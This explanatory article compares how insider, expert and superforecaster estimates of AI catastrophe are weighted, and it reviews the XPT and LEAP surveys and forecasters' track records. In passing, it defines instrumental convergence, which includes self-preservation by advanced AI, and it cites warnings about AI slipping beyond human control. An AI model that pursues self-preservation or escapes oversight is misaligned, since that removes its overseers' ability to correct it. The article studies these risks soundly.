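# Weighting Insiders and Outsiders in Expert Forecasts of AI Risk

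## What does it mean to weight an expert's forecast?

Weighting expert forecasts means deciding how much each person's estimate counts when an analyst combines several estimates into one. Researchers in ecology, medicine and engineering have long relied on expert judgement where data are scarce. In artificial intelligence (AI), the practice matters most for questions about catastrophe, because there is no record of how often advanced AI causes one. University researchers, policy analysts, generalist forecasters with good track records, and staff and leaders of the companies that build AI systems all offer probabilities. Their estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more.

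In this debate, an insider is someone who works at, leads or has a financial stake in a company developing frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. An outsider is a forecaster with no such position or stake. Either can be a domain expert, meaning someone with recognised knowledge of the subject.

An official deciding how much to spend on preparing for an AI disaster might hear one group put the chance at 10%, another at 2% and another at 0.5%. The official needs a single number or a defensible range, and the expected loss is twenty times higher at 10% than at 0.5%. More information may not close the gap. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, observe that people with similar training, working in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI risk. They advise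 planners to use forecasts to build scenarios instead of debating precise probabilities, as defense planners do with military contingencies. This removes some of the need for a single number, but an official who prepares for five scenarios still has to divide a budget among them, and it is hard to see how to do that without at least rough probabilities.

### What a forecast contains and how to score it

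A probability forecast gives the chance, from 0 to 100%, that an event will happen. A quantile forecast gives the values that a quantity has a stated chance of falling below. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, use both kinds in a monthly survey known as LEAP. One question was what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The typical expert's middle estimate was 18%, with a one-in-four chance that the share would be 9% or less and a one-in-four chance that it would exceed 28%. On this question, 47% of the total spread came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. Changing the experts' weights can shrink or widen the disagreement but does little about the uncertainty, which would remain even if the panel had only one member.

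Calibration measures how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster says 20%, the event occurs about one time in five. Calibration alone is easy to achieve, since anyone who knows that three in four events of some type occur can say 75% every time. Informativeness measures how much a forecast narrows the range of likely outcomes, through tight intervals or probabilities far from the average rate.

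The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25. In the invented example below, three events happened and the last did not.

| Forecaster | Event 1 (yes) | Event 2 (yes) | Event 3 (yes) | Event 4 (no) | Mean Brier score |
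|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0.228 |
| B | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| C | 90% | 90% | 90% | 20% | 0.018 |

Forecaster B is perfectly calibrated but gave no indication of which event would fail. Forecaster A is overconfident, and nearly all of A's penalty comes from the one miss. Forecaster C had some idea which event was different and scores far better than A or B.

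If an event's true probability is *q* and a forecaster says *p*, the expected Brier score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The forecaster controls only the second term, which is zero when *p* equals *q*, so honest reporting gives the best expected score. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper, and Murphy and colleagues use proper rules to award accuracy prizes. Scores help little with rare events, because forecasts that differ many times over can still have similar expected scores. If the true chance is 2%, a person who says 10% loses on average only 0.0064 per question, and a person who says 0.5% loses about 0.0002. Telling those two people apart takes a long run of comparable questions, which doesn't exist for an existential catastrophe.

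### Four things that "insider" runs together

People who argue for or against trusting insiders usually have one of four attributes in mind. Access to private information means seeing unreleased models, internal test results and plans. Subject knowledge means understanding how the systems work or how they could do harm. Having a stake means standing to gain money, career advancement or reputation from one answer. Forecasting skill means demonstrated accuracy in turning what one knows into probabilities. The table shows how the main groups compare on each attribute. Its entries describe typical members, and individuals vary a good deal.

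| Group | Private information | Subject knowledge | Stake | Forecasting skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | Widest view of their own firm | Strong on technology, variable on risk | Equity, fundraising, reputation | Seldom scored |
| Lab staff | Good, often limited to their own projects | Strong on technology, variable on risk | Salary, often equity | Seldom scored |
| Academic AI researchers | Little, unless they have company ties | Strong in their specialty, variable on risk | Grants and standing | Seldom scored |
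| Safety researchers | Depends on employer | Strong on risk arguments | Careers that assume the risk is serious | Seldom scored |
| Policy researchers | Little | Strong on law and institutions | Funders, published positions | Seldom scored |
| Superforecasters | None | Usually limited on AI | Small | High on short-range world events |

Company leaders are the clearest example of the difficulty, because there are reasons to give their forecasts both more and less weight. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours' review of forecasts of human-level AI, says they have the best view of the next generation of systems and have been among the most right about recent progress. It also notes that they have been too optimistic, have an incentive to hype their work, and hold their jobs partly because they are bullish on AI. The review ends by putting some weight on every group.

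An analyst can sometimes separate an expert's information from the expert's judgement. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Yet they ask the labs themselves to track how much of their research AI has automated, because nobody outside can measure it as well. Outsiders then estimate the probability using data that insiders supply. Their forecast leaves out whatever insiders know that does not fit into a metric.

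Knowledge of machine learning also needs to be separated from knowledge of AI risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with graduate training, publications or professional experience in machine learning. Of these, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that advanced AI systems would pursue common sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final aims. The figure was 70% among academics. Safety researchers knew the risk concepts better and the standard machine-learning methods slightly less well, but there were only about ten of them, most from one fellowship. Field also found that the least concerned respondents were the least familiar with the risk literature, and suggests that this gap in knowledge influences their assessment. It is just as plausible that people who already worry about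 AI risk are more likely to read about it. Familiarity with a theory's terms is also no evidence that the theory is right.

Knowing a subject also does not make someone good at forecasting it. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe their 2,778 respondents as experts in AI research, not in AI forecasting. Research in other fields gives some idea of how closely the two are related. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) asked 123 life scientists in six workshops to rate how well they and their colleagues would do on factual questions in their field. Self-ratings and peer ratings were closely correlated (0.85). Peer ratings generally rose with experience, but they did not significantly predict accuracy in any workshop. However, the workshops were small, and after discussion the better-regarded people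 did slightly better in five of the six, so there may be a weak link that the study could not detect.

Two later studies are consistent with this. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* reports a moderate link between accuracy and numeracy, but no detectable link with education, publications or experience. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, which asked 76 people questions about the Great Barrier Reef, found no clear difference between government, university and other participants, though published authors were somewhat better calibrated than the rest. Closeness to a subject may even reduce accuracy. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, researchers were more optimistic about studies in their own area, and their Brier scores there were slightly worse, though the difference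 could be due to chance.

*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* is a counterexample, in which experts had lower error than laypeople on all four questions after adjustment for age and gender. The results probably differ because this study compared experts with laypeople, while the others mostly compared people who all knew something about the topic. Some knowledge clearly helps, but studies have measured little benefit from further credentials. Most candidates for an AI panel already have the basic knowledge, so seniority is a weak reason to give one of them more weight than another.

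### How superforecasters are chosen

Superforecasters are the one group in the table whose members qualify by measured accuracy. The label comes from a geopolitical forecasting tournament funded by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. About 2,800 volunteers joined the Good Judgment Project, the entry led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, according to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016). The organisers ranked everyone by accuracy and gave the name to the top 60, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*. That is roughly the top 2%, the threshold Murphy and colleagues cite. People can also qualify through strong results on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Good Judgment's *Who are the Superforecasters?* puts the current professional network at nearly 200 and lists "quality, and other factors" alongside accuracy as grounds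 for promotion from the site.

The tournament also offers a rough comparison of forecasting skill with access to classified information. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes an estimate that the project beat a prediction market of intelligence analysts with such access by 25 to 30%, which AI Impacts interprets as a Brier score lower by that proportion. Much of the underlying data remains secret, and the analysts may have been forecasting outside their specialties. The result therefore shows that secret information does not guarantee better forecasts, but not how well specialists with that information would forecast in their own fields. The tournament also covered events that resolved soon, and 80,000 Hours points out that skill at forecasting these may not carry over to distant and radically new events.

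### How the make-up of a panel sets the weights

Most surveys of AI risk publish a plain average or a median (the middle answer when all are sorted). Both contain weights, though readers tend to take them as unweighted. A weighted average multiplies each person's probability by that person's weight and adds up the results, with the weights summing to 1. A plain average of 100 people gives each a weight of 0.01, so a group's influence equals its share of the respondents.

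An illustrative panel has 60 academics who all say 2%, 20 lab staff who say 10% and 20 superforecasters who say 0.5%. The mean is 3.3% and the median is 2%. Weighting the three groups equally gives 4.2%, and each member of the lab staff then has three times the weight of each academic. The table shows how the results change when the panel's membership changes but nobody changes their forecast.

| Academics / lab staff / superforecasters | Mean | Median | Three groups equal |
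|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 20 / 20 | 3.3% | 2% | 4.2% |
| 20 / 60 / 20 | 6.5% | 10% | 4.2% |
| 20 / 20 / 60 | 2.7% | 0.5% | 4.2% |

A few extreme answers have little effect on the median, but in these panels it equals the forecast of whichever group holds the majority, so it varies by a factor of twenty. Counting groups equally removes the effect of headcount but makes the result depend on how the organiser draws the groups. If the organiser splits the lab staff into engineers and safety staff, all still at 10%, there are four groups and the average is 5.6%.

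Survey organisers do not fully control who is in the sample either, because people choose whether to reply. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) pooled several groups, including attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, members of a Greek AI association and a list of leading technical researchers. Murphy and colleagues note that the theorists were more likely both to reply and to worry. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of machine-learning researchers, respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in academia. *Expert Survey* (2025), on research priorities in AI reliability and security, spread its outreach about evenly across specialties, but its 53 replies were not evenly spread.

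The most extreme case is an audience that selects itself. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median attendee at a Harvard event put the chance that AI causes human extinction or severe disempowerment in the 40–60% band. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, AI researchers gave a median of 5% to nearly the same question. Some of the difference comes from slightly different wording and a gap of more than two years, but much of it is probably due to who chose to attend.

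LEAP's organisers have done the most to make these hidden weights visible. Staff of leading AI labs made up 18% of the people on their target list and 8% of those who responded. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement many of whose members work on AI risk, made up 14% of the list and 28% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues corrected for these differences by raking, a standard polling technique that adjusts each respondent's weight until the panel matches the target list on traits such as age, education and employer. Raking raised the lab share to 16% and lowered the effective-altruist share to 12%. The organisers also gave computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts equal weight as groups, and reported superforecasters separately.

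Raking barely changed LEAP's headline results, as one would expect when the four expert groups mostly agreed. Those results came from early questions about AI progress, adoption and social effects. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the panel has since forecast global catastrophes from AI too. Raking could change the answer a good deal on a question that divides the groups more sharply. It also depends on the judgement behind the target list. LEAP's list consists of prominent people whom policymakers would be inclined to consult, and prominence is close to the quality that failed to predict accuracy in the workshops run by Burgman and colleagues.

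## How far apart are the groups on AI risk?

The widest measured gap is between domain experts and superforecasters. In 2022 the experts' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. Much less is known about insiders. Several employees of AI companies have published personal estimates of 10% or more, but these are not survey results.

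### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which also runs LEAP, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and existential risk in general, along with 89 superforecasters. Participants estimated the chance of global disasters, answered dozens of shorter-term questions, and debated in writing. According to FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the organisers tested bonus payments for people who both wrote persuasive rationales and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts.

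The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The table gives each group's median. In the rows about a single cause, the experts are specialists in that subject.

| Outcome by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% | 5.6 |
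| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |

FRI reports that the groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. This is true in percentage points, but the ratio between the groups' extinction estimates is nearly the same for both risks. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats. Some of the disagreement therefore seems to come from how people judge extreme risks in general rather than from what they know about AI. An analyst who gives AI specialists extra weight for their knowledge of AI also gives extra weight to how they judge extreme risks in general.

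The organisers warned that the experts were not a representative sample of their fields either. Commenters on FRI's announcement noted that, according to the full report, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective-altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter suggested that experts willing to spend months on such an unusual project may also be unusually open to arguments about extinction. Nobody has tested this, but if it is true, the table overstates the gap between typical specialists and superforecasters. The tournament's debates did little to close the gap in the table, since few participants changed their minds.

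### LEAP's risk questions in 2026

LEAP has a larger and broader panel. Murphy and colleagues describe 339 experts, recruited mainly from lists of computer scientists (61 participants), economists (66), people in the AI industry (57) and policy specialists (96). Industry was the hardest group to recruit. Its 57 participants came from a list of 1,640 people, a yield of about 3.5%, compared with 11% for policy. These are not exact response rates, because the organisers took only a random sample from some of the longer sources. The industry category is wider than "insider" as defined here, since it includes staff of well-funded AI companies that do not build frontier systems.

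The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of the panel's ninth survey, Wave 9, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. In one question, respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Most forecasters had in mind cyberattacks or AI errors in critical infrastructure. Both experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happened, had an even chance of coming by 2035.

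Experts also answered a question about an AI-caused catastrophe, defined by the same 10% threshold as in the XPT, under two assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

| AI-caused catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
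|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by five over the longer periods and by more than twelve up to 2030. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, because some expected smaller accidents to lead to protective rules first. Under rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. Under slow progress, AI's share was about 30%.

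FRI's summary of the wave treats the experts as one group. LEAP's four expert groups agreed closely in its early waves, but that agreement may not extend to forecasts of catastrophe. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study with 25 researchers, academics were more sceptical of explosive growth in AI capabilities than staff at frontier companies were. This gives some reason to expect a split on catastrophe, since expectations about speed have a large effect on estimates of risk, as the table shows.

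### Has the gap between experts and superforecasters narrowed?

The question about a harm event, on which superforecasters gave the higher figure, is weak evidence that the gap has reversed, because it concerns a much smaller kind of event. A tenth of the world's population is more than 800 million people, about 16 million times the 50 deaths in that question. A forecaster can think, without contradiction, that a deadly infrastructure failure is likely and that extinction is almost impossible.

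There is better evidence that the two groups have moved closer on the pace of progress. In LEAP's first three waves, superforecasters expected slightly less progress than experts. By Wave 8, which opened in April 2026, superforecasters expected more on at least one measure. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster gave 2028, and the median expert 2030, as the year when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more.

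FRI's summary of LEAP's Wave 9 gives median forecasts of catastrophe for experts only, and these are lower than the XPT experts' figures. The XPT experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20%, while LEAP's experts put it at 15% even when they assumed rapid progress.

A rough estimate is possible for AI alone. In LEAP's first wave, experts on average gave a 23% chance that panelists in 2030 would choose the rapid scenario as the best description of the world, a 49% chance that they would choose the moderate one, and a 28% chance that they would choose the slow one. If the risk in the moderate scenario is between the risks in the other two, the overall chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 is between 4% and 8%. The XPT's AI specialists said 12%. This calculation mixes averages with medians, and its scenario probabilities date from 2025. Experts would probably give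 rapid progress more weight today, which would move the result towards 8%.

The decline probably has more to do with who was on the panel than with experts becoming less worried. After raking, people with ties to effective altruism carry little of the weight in LEAP, while the many among the XPT's experts probably raised its figures. If superforecasters still put AI catastrophe near 2%, the gap has shrunk from almost sixfold to between twofold and fourfold, possibly without anyone changing their mind. Only a published superforecaster median for the Wave 9 question could show how large the gap is now.

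### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ* on the survey's methods. Other studies usually use the October 2023 round, by Grace and colleagues, as their benchmark. Respondents to that round had all published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) notes that the questions were almost identical to those in earlier rounds.

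One version of the risk question, which set no time limit, asked respondents how likely future progress in AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The spread of answers among researchers is therefore far wider than the gap between their median and that of any other group.

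Different respondents saw different wordings of the question. In the journal version of the study, Grace and Sandkühler report that 38% to 51% of researchers, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

Critics object to asking researchers for a probability of extinction at all. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that the question itself promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. A survey at University College London avoided this problem by asking more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries an open question, what worried them most about AI. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes that they mostly are not. This is compatible with the probability estimates, because a researcher who puts extinction at 5% may well name misinformation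 as the greatest worry, since it is already happening. The open question shows what worries researchers most, but officials who need a probability can't get one from it.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Similar caution applies here, because a policy preference is consistent with a wide range of probability estimates. Someone who puts extinction at 1% could reasonably want to slow down, while someone at 20% could oppose slowing down, believing that a less careful country would take the lead.

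Kauk also put the extinction question to 241 AI language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. An official who consults several chatbots could easily mistake this narrow range for a consensus. Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect what humans have written, including published surveys, so treating the models as another panel would count some human opinions twice.

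### What insiders have said in public

Company staff made many more public estimates of the risk in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected replies from people at the leading companies, and The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reported another estimate. A note in *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two more, including one from Geoffrey Irving, who has left both AI companies named below and may no longer count as an insider.

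| Person | Position | Probability of extinction | Period and conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Alignment science lead, Anthropic | Above 10% | Within a decade | Zeteo |
| Neel Nanda | Research scientist, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | None reported | The Jerusalem Post |
| Marcus Williams | OpenAI | 70%, as reported | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
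| Geoffrey Irving | Formerly Google DeepMind and OpenAI | About 50% | None stated | *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |

Company leaders have tended to be vaguer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could cover much more than extinction. Many other insiders give no number. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier companies warned of "a real risk" that AI development would accelerate beyond human understanding or control. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calling a loss of control "entirely possible". Jason Wolfe, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote of not knowing what probability to put on literal extinction. Readers could take a phrase such as "a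 real risk" to mean 1% or 30%, so an analyst can't include these statements in an average without inventing numbers for them.

The people in the table are also a poor sample of their colleagues. Most work on safety, and several gave their views during a public argument about extinction, when those who thought the risk negligible had less reason to post. But Coxon claimed that executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press, and Anna Wang of Anthropic said Coxon's fears were common among peers. The typical insider could therefore be more or less worried than the published figures suggest. Commercial and career motives could also lead people to overstate or understate the risk in public.

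Hubinger, an insider, put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10%. Under rapid progress, LEAP's median expert gave 5% to a less severe outcome over about 24 years. Murphy and colleagues note that leaders of frontier companies predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, which most of their panel rejects. This disagreement about speed explains some of the gap in risk estimates. Using LEAP's medians for 2100, someone who is 90% sure of rapid progress and otherwise expects slow progress would put the risk of catastrophe at 9.2%, while someone who is only 10% sure would put it at 2.8%, even though they agree on how dangerous each scenario is. But speed can't explain all of the gap between Hubinger and the panel, because LEAP's 5% already assumes rapid progress.

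### What limits the comparison

The studies differ most in how they define the outcome. AI Impacts' question counts permanent disempowerment, in which people might survive but lose control of their future, while a catastrophe in the XPT or LEAP requires hundreds of millions of deaths. Other studies use a much lower threshold. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome by 2030, but a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to qualify. LEAP's organisers used the same sum to define only a harm event. The forecast periods also vary, from three years to no limit.

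The choice of average can also change the apparent gap. AI researchers' median estimate of 5% is 13 times the XPT superforecasters' median of 0.38%. The researchers' mean, which a minority of very high answers pulls up to 16.2%, is 43 times the superforecasters' median. Both ratios are imperfect measures of disagreement because the researchers' question covered disempowerment as well as extinction, while the superforecasters' covered only extinction. The second ratio has the further problem of comparing a mean with a median.

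The answer format also affects estimates of very small probabilities. According to the discussion under FRI's announcement, when the XPT's organisers surveyed the public, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 10,000, gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An FRI employee replied there that the effect was probably weaker among the tournament's participants, because experts mostly had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousandth as large would change estimates by a factor of 1,000, far more than the gap between the two groups.

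Non-response affects every survey here, and the direction of the resulting bias is hard to predict. Sarma and colleagues note that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. These researchers might expect powerful AI sooner, which would raise estimates of risk, or expect it to go well, which would lower them. Raking doesn't correct for differences in worry between people who match on the variables used for weighting.

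## Who has forecast AI progress most accurately so far?

On AI questions that have resolved, domain experts have done somewhat better than superforecasters, though both groups expected much slower progress than occurred. Company leaders seem to have been closer on the overall pace, but several of their best-known predictions did not come true on time. Nobody has scored insiders and outsiders on the same questions, so most evidence of insiders' accuracy comes from public remarks.

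### The XPT questions that have resolved

The XPT allows the most direct comparison of experts with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives results for the 38 of the XPT's 172 questions that had resolved by 2025, which covered weapons, energy and carbon capture as well as AI. Across all 38, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, at about the 3rd percentile. Participants' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risk.

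The groups differed more on four outcomes in AI. Three were scores on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to each actual outcome.

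| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If forecasters are well calibrated, AI progress should be faster than their median forecast about half the time. Over many questions, the probability they gave to progress at least as fast as what occurred should therefore average about 50%. The experts' average was about 25%, and the superforecasters' was about 10%.

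The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but not across the full set of questions, probably in part because they did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology.

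Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual. That is more than five times the gap between the groups, so on these questions having many forecasters mattered much more than picking the right kind. Individuals also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecasts may have beaten the no-change algorithm but did not beat the trend algorithm. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the algorithms' success partly to the many questions about unlikely events and slow-moving quantities. Assuming no change would have failed badly on the four AI outcomes, so the no-change algorithm's good overall score is no reason to use it for AI.

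An earlier experiment also found that superforecasters expected slower AI progress than occurred. From 2021 to 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks. Sarma and colleagues report that superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margin and continued to do so in the second year, when machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated. Steinhardt's own predictions and the crowd forecast on Metaculus, another forecasting site, were the best calibrated. Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, so its result makes it harder to attribute accuracy to subject knowledge alone.

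### Todd's comparison of the groups

The broadest recent comparison covers 18 months of forecasts up to October 2026. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, concludes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that anyone who took a leader's "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. This is a generous allowance, because the top of that range is three times the leader's estimate.

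The largest errors were in mathematics. In forecasts for LEAP, Todd predicted that the best AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems written by mathematicians. Most panelists expected a lower score. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. Part of the later rise may come from corrections to the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Before the update, a correct solution would have earned nothing if the official answer was wrong. But the 40% score, which already exceeded Todd's forecast, came before the update.

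The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions in mathematics, each with a $1 million reward. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an open problem of this kind in about 2054. LEAP's panelists were more optimistic. Murphy and colleagues report that in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), conducted in August and September 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Todd counts one as solved by AI in September 2026, though he had given this only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw the advance, and the AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed his forecast as "pure fantasy".

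Revenue also grew faster than forecast. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue (the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve) by the end of 2026, but the two companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for frontier companies by the end of the year may be too high. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

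Todd is a LEAP panelist, so the forecasts he was judging included his own. He also chose which forecasts to discuss. But he reports his own errors in detail, and the benchmark and revenue figures are easy to check. The ranking of company leaders has weaker support because it depends on how one interprets their public statements, few of which included probabilities.

### LEAP's early results

LEAP's organisers have reported similar misses. In late 2025 the panel forecast the best AI score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

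A reader's comment under that article makes the miss look smaller. The test set contained only 15 problems, so a forecast of 14% meant about two correct answers, and GPT-5.2 gave five. The four best earlier models had each solved only one problem, but together they had solved three different ones. With so few questions, a little luck can change a score by several percentage points. But luck probably does not explain the whole miss, because Todd reports that the best score had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

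By Wave 8 of LEAP, superforecasters no longer predicted slower progress than experts. Their median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2047, and the experts' was 2050. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, and both dates assume that it arrives before 2100. Both groups also forecast the time horizon published by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. For an 80% success rate, superforecasters predicted a horizon of 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 and experts predicted 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

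Superforecasters also revised their views more than experts did. In a Forecasting Research Institute comparison, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale in both Wave 1 and Wave 8. The superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 and the experts' by 0.20, which halved the gap between them. Willingness to revise is part of forecasting skill, though these longer-range forecasts have yet to resolve. An analyst who now gives superforecasters less weight because their 2022 forecasts underestimated AI progress may overcorrect, since their views have moved closer to the experts'.

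### A survey of forecasts for 2025

Not every group underestimated AI. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the coming year, and Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, analysed the answers of 421 people. Most had some experience in the field, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome.

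| Question | Level when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
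| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

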